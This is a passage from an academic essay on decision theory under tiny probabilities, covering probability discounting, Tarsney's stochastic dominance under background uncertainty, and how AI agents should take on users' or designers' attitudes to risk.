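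People don't plan their days around one-in-a-trillion chances, which fits the view but is only weak evidence for it. The stakes in daily life are limited, and an expected utility maximizer wouldn't bother with a trillionth of an ordinary loss either.

### Four rules and one pair of gambles

Suppose that utility equals dollars and the threshold is 3%, which is unrealistically high but makes the arithmetic easy. This example restates one from *Tiny probabilities of vast value* as a draw of one ticket from a hundred.

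| Gamble | Tickets 1–49 | Ticket 50 | Ticket 51 | Tickets 52–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B statewise dominates A, because it pays $90 more on ticket 50 and the same on every other ticket.

The simplest rule drops each outcome whose probability is below the threshold and rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. This removes the $100 prize from both gambles, leaving A with 50 tickets worth $10 out of 99 and B with 49 out of 98, so the rule prefers A. Under this rule, raising a prize from $10 to $100 makes the gamble worse, because the $100 prize is rare enough to ignore. Many defenders would let the ignored outcomes break ties, but that doesn't help here, because the rule already ranks A above B.

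State Discounting applies the threshold to states of the world. To compare A and B, we group tickets that give the same pair of payoffs into one state. Tickets 50 and 51 are then separate states with a probability of 1% each, so the rule ignores both. The gambles tie on the remaining states, and the tie-break favours B.

Tail Discounting orders the outcomes from worst to best and removes probability equal to the threshold from each end. Before rescaling, this leaves both gambles with a 46% chance of nothing and a 48% chance of $10.

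Stochastic Discounting adds up value in steps, as Buchak's formula does. It multiplies each increase in value by the chance of getting at least that much, and stops when this chance falls below the threshold. It treats losses the same way, counting down from zero. Both gambles give a 51% chance of at least $10, and in both the chance of $100 is below the threshold.

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
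|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $6.00 | $6.90 | B |
| Drop unlikely outcomes | $5.05 | $5.00 | A |
| State Discounting | $5.00 | $5.00 | B, on the tie-break |
| Tail Discounting | $5.11 | $5.11 | B, on the tie-break |
| Stochastic Discounting | $5.10 | $5.10 | B, on the tie-break |

Apart from the tie-break, Tail Discounting is a rank-dependent theory. With a threshold of t, its risk function for a chance p is 0 if p is below t, 1 if p is above 1 − t, and (p − t)/(1 − 2t) in between. Buchak's theory excludes this function because the function is flat at both ends, so improving an outcome in either tail does not change the gamble's value.

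State Discounting does worse in other cases. Suppose the threshold is 2%. Gamble X pays $1,000 on tickets 1 and 2 and nothing otherwise, Y pays $10 on every ticket, and Z pays $1,000 on ticket 1 and $1 on the rest. X beats Y, because its two winning tickets form a single state with a probability of 2%, which is just large enough to count. Y beats Z, because the rule drops ticket 1, leaving $10 against $1. But Z beats X, because tickets 1 and 2 are now different states, and dropping both leaves $1 against nothing.

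If we sort the tickets into states for all three gambles at once, Y comes out best and the preferences are no longer circular. But then a person who chooses Y from the three will switch to X when Z is removed, even though she didn't want Z. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise discounting rule leads either to circular preferences or to choices much like a fanatic's, and that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

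### Splitting an outcome

A threshold for single outcomes depends on what counts as one outcome. If winning a particular $10 banknote counts as a different outcome from winning another, we can describe any prize so finely that every version has a negligible probability. The obvious remedy is to group outcomes that the person finds equally good.

That remedy fails when the payoffs really do differ slightly. Lauwers and Vallentyne's version of the Pasadena game splits each gain into many gains of slightly different sizes and leaves the losses whole. With Buffon's threshold, the simplest rule now counts gains only from tosses 1, 3 and 5 but losses up to toss 12, which lowers the game's value from 73 cents to 31. Tail and Stochastic Discounting avoid this because they depend on the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, and splitting the gains finely hardly changes that chance.

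Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, instead applies the threshold to how abnormal a state would be, not how probable it is. A particular ticket is unlikely to win a fair lottery, but its winning wouldn't be abnormal, since some ticket has to win. Dividing the lottery into more tickets therefore doesn't make any of them ignorable. But if one option is better than another in an abnormal state and the same in every other state, the two still count as equally good, so this theory needs a tie-break too.

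### Near the threshold

With a sharp threshold, a tiny difference in probability can matter more than any difference in value. Someone with Buffon's threshold prefers a 1.01-in-10,000 chance of saving one life to a 0.99-in-10,000 chance of saving a billion, an extreme case of what Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. She will also pay a fixed sum to raise the chance of a prize from just below the threshold to just above it, however small the increase. A defender can call the threshold vague, or discount the probabilities just above it, but a large enough prize makes up for the discount.

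Barrington's *Deontological decision theory* (2022) lists further objections to ignoring unlikely states. An agent who ignores them won't care if an ignored risk becomes much smaller or the outcome it threatens becomes much worse. A tie-break answers this only when the options are otherwise exactly equal.

Someone with unbounded utility is still fanatical about probabilities above the threshold. If she uses Monton's threshold, she would give up any sure good for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a large enough prize. The mugger only has to convince her that he has that chance of delivering it. Buffon's threshold makes this much harder, but using it also means ignoring the danger of a fatal crash each time she drives.

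Nicholas Smith suggests that the threshold might not apply to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and that it may vary between situations. The first suggestion would exempt gambles like A and B from discounting, but it would also exempt the mugger's offer, which has only a few possible outcomes.

### Small risks that add up

Suppose an industrial process has a one-in-100,000 chance of killing someone each time it runs. Buffon would ignore this. After 100,000 independent runs, the chance that it has killed at least one person is

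1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%.

In a 2016 criticism of Smith, Yoav Isaacs used a problem about choices over time to argue that rational people can't neglect very small probabilities. Smith replied that we should evaluate relevantly similar choices together, and Monton later gave the same answer. This answer works for the industrial process, because a plan for 100,000 runs carries a risk too high for any sensible threshold to exclude.

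But whether the risk counts now depends on the length of the plan. If a manager with Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000 plans ten runs at a time, the chance of a death is just under the threshold and she ignores it, but if she plans eleven, she counts it in full. Thoma found a similar dependence in Buchak's theory, but there the effect of a longer plan is gradual.

A person who ignores very small probabilities can also end up acting on one when it is split across a series of choices. Suppose her threshold is just under 1%. She will risk a cent for a 1% chance of $10. If she wins, she will risk the $10 for a 1% chance of $10,000, and then the $10,000 for a 1% chance of $10 million. At the start, this policy gives her a one-in-a-million chance of $10 million, which she would have ignored in a single offer.

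Risks add up across people too. In an example from *Tiny probabilities of vast value*, someone fires into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys the excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is negligible, so the shot is better for each of them if they ignore small probabilities. Yet the bullet will very probably hit somebody. In another example, many defence stations could each try to deflect an asteroid. Each station's chance of succeeding is negligible, but if they all try, they will almost certainly save the Earth. If every operator ignores her own small chance, the asteroid hits. The operators could instead consider what they can achieve as a group, but then whether one of them should act depends on how many other stations there are, even if she can't influence them.

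Risk analysts call a risk that is small enough to ignore "de minimis". Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that a de minimis threshold does not belong in a theory of how people should decide. Either people who use it will ignore risks they shouldn't ignore, or people with ordinary abilities and limited information can't use it. Suppose a product is certain to kill exactly one of its ten million users. If we apply the threshold to each user separately, we ignore a certain death. To avoid this, we have to add up the risks to all users, and to be consistent we must include the other small risks they face, which nobody can list.

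Defenders of the de minimis principle answer that it is useful in practice. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022), its critics Stefánsson and Lundgren return to the choice between applying the threshold locally and globally.

American regulators have often treated an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as acceptable. An agency with limited staff can have good reason to set such risks aside and work on larger dangers first. An expected utility maximizer could do the same, so the practice doesn't support probability discounting. It also doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. If 300 million people each face it, about 300 of them will get cancer as a result. A thousand such risks together would give each person about a one in a thousand chance of cancer. If two food preservatives are equally cheap and effective, the threshold is no reason to use the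 more dangerous one.

### Paying to keep a terrible gamble

Tail and Stochastic Discounting avoid the problems with dominance above, but they violate the independence axiom. Suppose the threshold is 2%. Getting nothing for certain is better than a coin toss that pays $1 on heads and costs $1 million on tails. Now suppose someone has a 2% chance of facing this toss and otherwise gets $1. Her chance of losing the million is 1%, so Stochastic Discounting ignores it and values the package at 99 cents. If we replace the toss with nothing, the package gives a 98% chance of $1, worth 98 cents. She therefore prefers the package with the toss, and would do so even if the possible loss were a billion dollars. With a threshold of 1%, Tail Discounting leads to the same choice.

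*Tiny probabilities of vast value* uses this preference in a money pump. The person owns the package with the toss, and if the 2% event happens, she may swap the toss for getting nothing. She knows she would swap, so her package is effectively worth 98 cents. A dealer offers to take away her right to swap, for a fee of half a cent. She accepts, because she values what remains at about 98.5 cents. But she could have had the same package for free by keeping the right and not using it.

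People who make the Allais choices can escape a money pump by being resolute, which requires them to take a guaranteed $1 million when they would rather gamble. Here a resolute person would have to accept an even chance of losing $1 million for the sake of $1, which is much harder to defend. A rule of refusing any plan that costs more than an otherwise identical one would stop this dealer, but he can get around it by slightly changing the probabilities. *Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024) concludes that the money pump for independence undermines the case for discounting small probabilities.

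The half cent matters less than the preference behind it. A defender can reply that the 2% threshold makes this preference look worse than it is. With Monton's threshold, the person would be planning for an event less likely than one in a quadrillion, so she can reasonably expect never to face the toss. But if the event did happen, the toss would no longer be improbable, and her plan would still be to take it.

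## Stochastic dominance under background uncertainty

Tail and Stochastic Discounting respect stochastic dominance but give up independence. Christian Tarsney gives up far more in *Exceeding Expectations*, where he argues that the only thing rationality forbids is choosing an option that another available option stochastically dominates. Someone who follows this rule may either pay the mugger or refuse.

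The rule looks far too permissive. Suppose one option saves 1,000 lives with probability 0.5 and another saves 10 lives with probability 0.51. The second gives a slightly better chance of saving anyone, so the first doesn't dominate it, and the rule allows either choice. Tarsney answers that nobody faces such options in isolation. If what matters is the total value in the world, the outcome of either option also depends on everything else that happens, and nobody knows how much value the rest contains. Adding this uncertainty to both options can make one dominate the other, even if neither would dominate in isolation.

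### Adding noise to a simple choice

Suppose an agent can save one life for certain or take an even chance of saving three lives or none. By itself, the gamble doesn't stochastically dominate the sure option, because it gives a lower chance of saving at least one life.

We now add a background amount of value, measured in lives, that may be positive or negative and is independent of the choice. It follows a Laplace (double-exponential) distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away at the same rate on both sides. The scale b sets how widely the distribution spreads. For any x at or below zero, the chance that the background is x or less is ½e^(x/b).

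| Chance that the total is at least | −5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure life, b = 1 | 99.88% | 81.6% | 50.0% | 0.9% |
| Gamble, b = 1 | 99.82% | 73.8% | 55.8% | 3.6% |
| Sure life, b = 10 | 72.6% | 54.8% | 50.0% | 33.5% |
| Gamble, b = 10 | 73.6% | 56.5% | 52.2% | 35.6% |

When b is 1, the sure life is still less likely to result in a low total. When b is 10, the gamble is more likely to reach any given level, including levels not in the table.

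The lower tail determines where the change happens. With the sure life, the total is x or less if the background is x − 1 or less. With the gamble, the background must be x or less if the gamble fails, and x − 3 or less if it succeeds. For x at or below zero, the gamble is no more likely to leave a total that low if

½(e^(x/b) + e^((x−3)/b)) ≤ e^((x−1)/b).

Dividing by e^(x/b) removes x, so the same condition applies at every level in the lower tail. If we write y for e^(−1/b), it becomes 1 + y³ ≤ 2y, or

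(1 − y)(1 − y − y²) ≤ 0.

Since y is below 1, it must be at least 0.618, so b must be at least about 2.08. When b is that large, the gamble does strictly better at higher levels, so it dominates.

The inequality also holds exactly when a CARA agent with α = 1/b finds the gamble at least as good as the sure life. A general theorem proved by Mu and colleagues implies that, with Laplace noise, accepting a favourable gamble dominates refusing it exactly when this agent would be willing to accept it. Anyone who respects dominance and takes the background into account can therefore be no more cautious about such a gamble than the CARA agent. If b is large, they can be only very slightly cautious about small stakes.

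### Tarsney's two theorems

Let D(x) be the chance that option A itself yields at least x, minus the chance that option B does. A's upside is the area between D and zero where D is positive, and its downside is the area where D is negative. The upside minus the downside equals A's average yield minus B's.

Under Tarsney's sufficiency theorem, A dominates B once the background is included if the ratio of upside to downside exceeds the largest factor by which the background's probability density changes between two points within a certain distance of each other. That distance is the width of the range of payoffs over which D differs from zero.

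For the gamble on three lives, D is −½ between 0 and 1 and +½ between 1 and 3, so the upside is 1 and the downside ½, a ratio of 2. Over a distance of 3, a Laplace density changes by a factor of at most e^(3/b), which is below 2 if b is above 4.33. The theorem therefore guarantees dominance for any such b, although here dominance already begins at b = 2.08.

The theorem is useful only if the background has what Tarsney calls large tails, meaning that the density's proportional rate of change has a finite upper limit. Laplace distributions and heavier-tailed ones such as the Cauchy meet this condition. Stretching such a background brings the factor down towards 1. So for any two options with finitely many payoffs, the one with the higher average stochastically dominates once the background is stretched far enough.

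The necessity theorem sets a limit in the other direction. Write D⁻ for the size of D where it is negative, and β for the background's density. A can dominate B only if

max D(x) > max ∫ D⁻(x − y)β(y) dy,

where each side takes its largest value over all x. The left side is the most that A can add to the chance of reaching any level when we consider only the options' own payoffs. The right side is the most that A's downside takes away from the chance of reaching some level once the background is included.

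### "Some noise" and our own uncertainty

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) independently proved a more general result in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*. For two gambles with finite averages, some independent noise makes the first dominate the second if and only if the first has a higher average. Adding further independent noise never undoes the dominance.

The required noise can be fairly modest. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, Pomatto and colleagues construct a noise distribution that gives 99% of its weight to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $3,500. The other 1% has heavier tails, and the overall standard deviation is $3,525. They also show that a single noise distribution with a standard deviation below $3,000 works for every pair of gambles whose payoffs lie between −$10 and $10 and whose averages differ by at least $1.

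None of this shows that our actual uncertainty has the right shape. Noise with a lowest possible value can't make the gamble on three lives dominate, because the worst possible total is still one life lower if the agent gambles. Normal noise can't either, whatever its standard deviation. The lower tail of a normal distribution gets proportionally steeper the further down we go, so for any low enough total, the agent is less likely to end up below it by saving one life for sure.

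With a standard deviation of 100 lives, this happens about 48 standard deviations below the average, where the chance of a total that low is less than one in 10^500. Yet that is enough to make the sure life permissible. If the agent gives even a one-in-10^100 chance to a Laplace background with b = 100 instead of the normal one, the tail becomes thick enough that the gamble is required again. So what the rule requires can depend on possibilities far less likely than those Monton would ignore. A defender could count only levels with a reasonable chance of mattering, but that would bring back a threshold and its problems.

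### Why long shots usually remain optional

Tarsney compares two options when the background value follows a Laplace distribution with a 95% chance of being within 500 lives of its average. The first option does nothing. The second has a 50% chance of causing one death, a chance p of saving two lives, and otherwise no effect. The second option has the higher average if p is above 0.25, and it stochastically dominates the first if p is above about 0.2523. In this ordinary case, the dominance rule is almost as strict as maximizing the average.

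If success saves 2,000 lives instead of two, acting has the higher average once p is above 0.00025, but it dominates only if p is above about 0.0030, twelve times as high. A larger prize would hardly lower this second threshold, because 2,000 extra lives already outweigh almost any shortfall in the background.

The same thing happens when the alternative is a sure good. If a long shot fails, the outcome is worse by the amount of the sure good, and no prize can compensate for this at low levels of total value unless the chance of winning is high enough. For a sure good of s lives, Tarsney estimates the minimum chance as roughly s divided by the interquartile range of the background (the width of its middle half). If that range is a billion lives, a long shot needs a chance of around one in 100 million to dominate saving ten people.

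This gives the mugger's victim a better answer than ignoring small probabilities. Suppose her five dollars could otherwise save a thousandth of a life. With the same background uncertainty, she may refuse if she thinks his chance of delivering is well below one in a trillion. As long as her confidence stays below that level, she needn't become more doubtful with every arrow he adds. The threshold is also lower for smaller sure goods, so she doesn't have to ignore the risk of a fatal crash.

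Stochastic dominance might still require taking some real long shots. Suppose someone can either save 100 lives for certain or reduce the risk of human extinction by one in a billion, and that humanity's survival would allow 10^52 future lives. Tarsney thinks the second option probably dominates if the interquartile range of the background uncertainty is well above 10^11 lives. If she can reduce the risk by only one in 10^30, the average gain is still 10^22 lives, but she is permitted to save the 100 people unless the background uncertainty is enormously wider.

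Stochastic dominance ranks the Altadena game above the Pasadena game, but by itself it lets an agent take a sure $100 instead of playing the St Petersburg game. Tarsney shows that under background uncertainty, she must play if the price is below some finite threshold and may refuse if it is above. If the background is a Laplace distribution over dollars with scale b, the CARA condition puts that threshold at about $10 when b is $1,000, $20 when b is $1 million and $30 when b is $1 billion.

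Some philosophers reject dominance for such gambles because of cases like the St Petersburg tickets X, Y and Z. Tarsney accepts the odd result that averaging two tickets' payoffs can produce a ticket better than either. This result is no worse than what other theories imply about infinite averages, but it makes dominance more questionable here than for finite gambles.

### Is the background like that?

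Tarsney gives three reasons to think that our uncertainty about the world's total value has large tails. First, without large tails, we would have to be almost infinitely more confident in one extreme total than in another that differs from it by a single life, with no evidence to distinguish them. Second, the size of the universe has no known upper limit. On one prior that cosmologists have proposed for finite universes, multiplying a very large volume by eight only reduces the chance that the universe exceeds it to a quarter of what it was. Third, if someone is unsure which distribution is right, her overall distribution has tails as heavy as those of the heaviest-tailed distribution she takes seriously.

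The last reason is the strongest because it assumes so little. The cosmological argument depends on a choice of prior that observations can't settle, as Tarsney acknowledges. If that prior is right, the expected total doesn't exist, which is a much bigger problem for expected value than for dominance. An infinite universe is a problem for both, but dominance can still be applied. If neither option changes the chances of the various infinite totals, the agent can compare the options by what they do in the finite cases.

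Tarsney suggests that the background uncertainty has an interquartile range of at least a billion lives. About 100 billion people have ever lived, along with far more animals, and nobody knows whether their lives were good on balance. Anyone who includes all of them in the total will find it hard to dispute a range that wide.

The assumption that the gamble is independent of the background is a more serious difficulty. Suppose the gamble on three lives succeeds exactly when the background is above zero. It still has an even chance of success, but it always fails when the background is bad. A very low total is therefore more likely with the gamble than with the sure life, so the gamble never dominates, however wide the background is.

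Real choices can have weaker versions of this link. If we are unsure which creatures are conscious, the answer might affect both the value of a project and the value of everything that has happened so far. Under evidential decision theory, the choices of similar agents elsewhere also link the background to the agent's own choice. These links don't always prevent dominance, but the theorems no longer guarantee it. Tarsney's argument works best for modest local projects whose success is not evidence about the rest of the universe.

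### Agents who don't care about the total

The theorems assume that payoffs add to the background, but not that the agent maximizes the average. Someone with a bounded utility function for total value must also choose the dominant option, and so must someone with Buchak's risk function. Their theories rank simple gambles differently in isolation, but much of the difference disappears when the background uncertainty is wide.

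Tarsney points out that an agent who also cares about promises, friends or her own projects will still have very wide background uncertainty if she gives any serious weight to the world's total value. If she cares only about her village or herself, her background uncertainty is narrower, though often still wide compared with everyday stakes. For an even bet to win $1,100 or lose $1,000, Mu and colleagues calculate that accepting is dominant if her wealth follows a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of about $15,600. Accepting is also dominant if her wealth follows a normal distribution with a mean of $100,000 and a standard deviation of at least about $33,400, provided it can't fall below zero. This floor removes the part of the lower tail that would otherwise prevent dominance.

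Someone who cares about the difference she makes is harder to persuade. Tarsney imagines Methuselah, the only sentient being in the universe, who must choose between 100 happy years for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Then a magic box adds or subtracts a random number of years, drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10,000. The long shot now stochastically dominates the safe option. For example, it gives him a 50.2% chance of ending with at least 100 happy years, compared with 50% for the safe option.

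Tarsney says that a utilitarian choosing on behalf of others is in the same position, with the rest of the universe in place of the box. This is convincing if she cares about total welfare the way Methuselah cares about his years. But she might think that helping the first hundred people matters more to what she ought to do than helping the next hundred, whatever happens in other galaxies. The value she adds to the background then isn't proportional to the number she helps, so stochastic dominance doesn't require her to be risk-neutral about that number.

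### What the rule leaves open

In *Infinite Ethics 101*, Nuño Sempere calls it absurd to replace expected value with dominance, because this leaves the comparison undefined when neither option dominates. He would use dominance only as a backup when expected values fail. Tarsney's rule permits both options when neither dominates, so strictly it does give a verdict. But Sempere is right that the rule doesn't help someone choose between them.

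With background uncertainty, stochastic dominance rules out many of the worst choices it would otherwise permit. For example, the 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives dominates the 51% chance of saving ten once b reaches about 2.5 lives. The choices it still leaves open mostly involve long shots or stakes that are large compared with the background uncertainty, and Tarsney considers this freedom an advantage for long shots.

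A deeper problem is that the rule judges one choice at a time. Ignoring the background for simplicity, suppose someone swaps a sure $1 for an even chance of $3 or nothing, and then swaps that gamble for a sure 90 cents. Neither swap gives her a dominated option, but she ends up with ten cents less than she started with. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms rule this out by requiring her preferences to be consistent with one another. Tarsney could apply dominance to whole plans, but the chooser would then sometimes have to refuse a swap only because of what she gave up earlier. Resolute choosers do this, but Gustafsson thinks rationality can't require it.

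Tarsney also offers a more modest conclusion, that his theorems can supplement the standard axioms without replacing them. Sempere's objection doesn't affect this conclusion. An agent can keep complete preferences and still learn that her uncertainty about the world rules out much of the caution she thought was available.

### Can fanaticism return?

For any sure good and any tiny probability, a wide enough background makes some long shot with that probability of success dominate the sure good. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, uses such backgrounds to argue against people who reject fanaticism. But for any one background, there is some probability below which no prize can make a long shot dominate a given sure good. Accepting dominance therefore doesn't commit an agent with a particular background to full fanaticism.

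Heavier tails alone don't lower the required probability. When Tarsney replaces the Laplace background with a much heavier-tailed Cauchy distribution that has the same 95% range, the required chance of saving 2,000 lives rises from 0.30% to 0.95%. The Cauchy distribution puts more probability near the centre, where losing one life makes the most difference.

Spreading the background probability over a much larger range lowers the chance a long shot needs for dominance. Tarsney cites an extrapolation from one model of the early universe that puts its size at at least 10^(10^(10^122)) times a standard cosmological volume. If someone were certain of such a universe and had no idea whether life in it was good on average, almost any chance the mugger could name might be high enough for the long shot to dominate. But suppose she gives a one-in-ten chance to a Laplace background with b at a billion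 lives, and the rest to universes of unimaginable size. A long shot then still needs about a one-in-a-billion chance to dominate saving ten people, because the smaller Laplace background keeps enough probability near the centre.

Tarsney would accept whatever long shots turn out to be dominant, because he thinks the case for dominance is much stronger than our intuitions about tiny probabilities. This is consistent, but it makes the protection against fanaticism depend on cosmology. A person who learned that the universe was almost certainly vast might no longer be permitted to refuse the mugger, even though nothing about him or his threat had changed.

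## Whose attitude to risk an AI should adopt

If Buchak is right, two rational people can want the same things, believe the same things and still choose differently. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, give the example of Nate and Kate, who are each planning dinner. Both would enjoy a fashionable new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre old one, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the new one. Nate tries the new restaurant and Kate books the old one. An AI assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds couldn't tell which restaurant to choose for either of them.

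### One rescue or a hundred

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes a computer that must send a rescue team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Going to the second saves more people on average, 1.5, but Thoma thinks many people would choose the first after careful thought, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. Someone who values every life equally and has the risk function r(p) = p² would also choose the first, because she values the gamble at only 0.75 lives.

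Suppose a designer must set one rule for many independent rescues like this one. In each, choosing the second accident over the first gives an even chance of saving two more people or one fewer. These are the bets Samuelson offered his colleague, with a life in place of each $100.

| Rescues under one rule | Lives saved by the safe rule | Average saved by the risky rule | Chance that the risky rule saves fewer |
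|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | about 1 in 10²⁶ |

Even if the designer has the same risk function as the user, r(p) = p², he prefers the risky rule for three or more rescues, just as Samuelson's colleague accepts a series of three or more bets.

Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. A machine can stand in for its user or the person who would otherwise have made the decision, or for the designers and regulators responsible for all machines of its kind. Thoma's earlier argument about the long run concerned one person who faces many risks, but a human rescue coordinator may face a choice like this only once. Before machines made such decisions, nobody controlled enough of them for their combined outcome to matter.

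The designer can't persuade a cautious user by appealing to cooperation. Shared traffic rules make every driver safer, but a uniform rule for rescues doesn't change the odds in any single rescue. The designer and the user also can't both have their way, because the machine can go to only one of the two accidents.

Programmers usually specify a function that scores outcomes, then build or train the machine to maximize the average score. Thoma points out that this makes the machine risk-neutral about whatever the function measures. The standard method therefore already favours the designer's point of view, though programmers rarely acknowledge this.

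### When the total should decide

The case for risk neutrality depends on how much better the gamble is on average. In another version of Thoma's example, the team has only a 34% chance of saving the three people, so the gamble saves 1.02 lives on average. Over 100 rescues, the risky rule has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the safe one. Reducing that chance to 1% would take roughly 27,000 rescues.

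It also depends on the rescues being independent, which is a strong assumption about machines that run the same software. Suppose the designer's estimate of 50% is itself uncertain, and the true chance of success is equally likely to be 30% at every accident or 70% at every accident. The average is still 1.5 lives per rescue. But over 100 rescues, the risky rule now has about a 39% chance of saving fewer people, and this rises towards 50% with more rescues, because repetition evens out luck at individual accidents but not an error that all the machines share.

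Thoma's other example is less convincing as a case of reasonable caution. A self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. Thoma thinks many people would stay in lane to rule out killing two. But someone with r(p) = p² would change lanes even in a single case, because this function roughly doubles the weight of both dangers. Someone with a risk function of the form pᵏ would stay only if k were above about 480. An expected utility maximizer would stay only if they thought two deaths were more than three times as bad as one.

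Another argument for the risky rule in the rescue case doesn't rely on large numbers. Suppose someone knows that she will be one of the four people at risk, but not which one. The safe rule gives her a 25% chance of rescue and the risky rule gives her 37.5%. However cautious she is, she should prefer the higher chance of surviving. The machine's operator may be averse to saving nobody, but it is hard to see why that should outweigh what everyone at risk would want.

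A risk-neutral assistant that invests retirement savings for a million customers may be almost certain to increase their total wealth, but a customer who loses her savings gets no share of the others' gains. Because each customer bears the results of her own gamble, the total is a poor reason for risk neutrality here, though it is a good reason when a machine's choices affect something that matters as a total, such as the number of people who survive.

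Thoma thinks neither answer is obviously right, and suggests that the right one may vary with the context. If machines copy their users, more people may die than necessary. If designers impose risk neutrality, companies or governments take control of decisions that individuals used to make, on matters where reasonable people disagree. It also seems unfair to blame a user for a choice that made sense only from the designer's point of view, or a designer for the combined result of copying cautious users.

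### Copying the user or offering a menu

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two ways of designing an assistant. A proxy agent represents its user and copies her attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude that its developers have fixed or tightly limited, much as a pension provider offers a cautious, a moderate and an aggressive fund. An intermediate design could copy the user's attitude unless that would be reckless, or start with a default attitude and adjust it a little.

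A proxy, which copies the user's attitude to risk, is the natural choice for an assistant that writes emails or arranges meetings in her name, since other people will take its actions as hers. It is less suitable if this endangers others. For example, a user may be so averse to being late that her self-driving car goes 30 miles an hour over the speed limit.

The choice also depends on whether people care about risk for its own sake, a question on which Buchak and Pettigrew disagreed. Suppose a financial adviser secretly stakes a cautious client's savings on a very risky bet and wins. If the client cares only about the money, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest, she has lost nothing she values, so an AI assistant may use any strategy that gets good results. If she also dislikes having her savings put at risk, she has lost something she values. But even a client who cares only about the money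 can object to the bet, because in Buchak's view each person may decide how to pursue her own ends, and the adviser made that decision for her.

It is harder for an AI to copy a user's attitude to risk when her attitudes conflict. The brokerage Charles Schwab calculated how $10,000 would have grown between 1970 and 2014. A conservative portfolio would have reached about $390,000, with a maximum loss of 14%, while an aggressive one would have reached about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. If a user approves only the safest investments, an assistant that learns from her approval may help her end up with far less than she wanted for retirement.

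Clatterbuck and colleagues favour off-the-shelf tools for most purposes. Developers could test several travel assistants, for instance, and publish how often each one's users miss flights and how long they wait in airports. Users would choose among the assistants on offer, but these would not include an investment assistant that puts everything into lottery tickets. OpenAI funded this work, and the proposal gives developers a good deal of control but also makes them more responsible for the results.

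### Measuring a user's attitude

A proxy needs to know its user's attitude to risk, which is hard to measure. In a 2002 experiment, the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury gave people ten choices between a safe gamble, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff was the same in both gambles and rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person takes the safe gamble four times and then switches. Between 56% and 81% of the participants, depending on the stakes, were more cautious than that.

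This kind of test can't show why a person is cautious. Someone who values every cent equally and has r(p) = p² takes the safe gamble six times, and so does an expected utility maximizer whose utility is the square root of the payoff. But they value other gambles differently, such as a coin toss that pays £200 or £100, so an assistant with only these ten answers couldn't work out what to choose for either of them.

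When Holt and Laury paid real money, people became more cautious as the stakes rose, but they did not when the payoffs were imaginary. An assistant that asks its user what she would do with a large sum may therefore underestimate her caution. In a 2014 review, Holt and Laury also found little correlation between people's attitudes to risk in different tasks, and even the order of people from most to least cautious changed with the method.

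Asking people how willing they are to take risks works surprisingly well. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 Germans, and the answers predicted choices in experiments with real payoffs. People's attitudes to risk in driving, health, careers, sport and money correlated with one another at around 0.5, and a single factor accounted for about 60% of the variation. Such answers are good enough to sort users into broad groups, but someone who leaves little time to catch flights may still be careful with her pension.

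Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest asking each user one question, answered on a scale from 0 to 10, and using the answer to match them with one of a few ready-made assistants. The most cautious assistant would have its user arrive at the airport six hours before an international flight, and the boldest would have them arrive one hour before. Each assistant could then learn from the user's choices in one area of life without applying what it learns to other areas. The suggestion fits the evidence, but the participants in these studies weren't instructing an assistant, and people may want an assistant to be more careful than they are.

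### Caution on behalf of strangers

Buchak argues that when we choose for someone else, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. Her example is a carpool driver who discovers that the seat belts in the back don't work. He needs his passengers' permission to drive them without seat belts, but not to stop for repairs and make them late, even if they would all have preferred to take the risk.

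People tend to be more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves. Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) quotes a meta-analysis by Pavel Atanasov of 18 studies with 4,784 participants, which found an average difference of 0.15 standard deviations. The difference was 0.33 standard deviations when losses were possible, and there was no significant difference when people could only gain.

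Clatterbuck and colleagues object that too much caution also harms people. A client whose financial planner is more timid than she is loses a chance of a better retirement. If we treat that as less serious than exposing her to a loss, we are already assuming a strong kind of risk aversion. The seat belt example doesn't answer this objection, because it weighs a risk of death against a short delay. The rule's results also depend heavily on what counts as "within reason". A coin toss for £100 or nothing is worth £25 if the limit is r(p) = p², and £12.50 if it is r(p) = p³.

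The rule is most plausible when one stranger will bear the whole result and can't be consulted. If the rescue computer applied it to the number of lives saved in each rescue, it would save about 50 fewer people per 100 rescues.

Some philosophers have applied the rule to people who don't exist yet, and concluded that preventing human extinction is less valuable than it seems, because humanity's survival carries great risks of its own. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) questions this extension of the rule. On Mogensen's view, respecting people's attitudes means first working out what each person's prospects are worth to her, then combining the results. Mogensen finds no satisfactory way of combining them when our choice also affects who will exist.

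### Groups that disagree about risk

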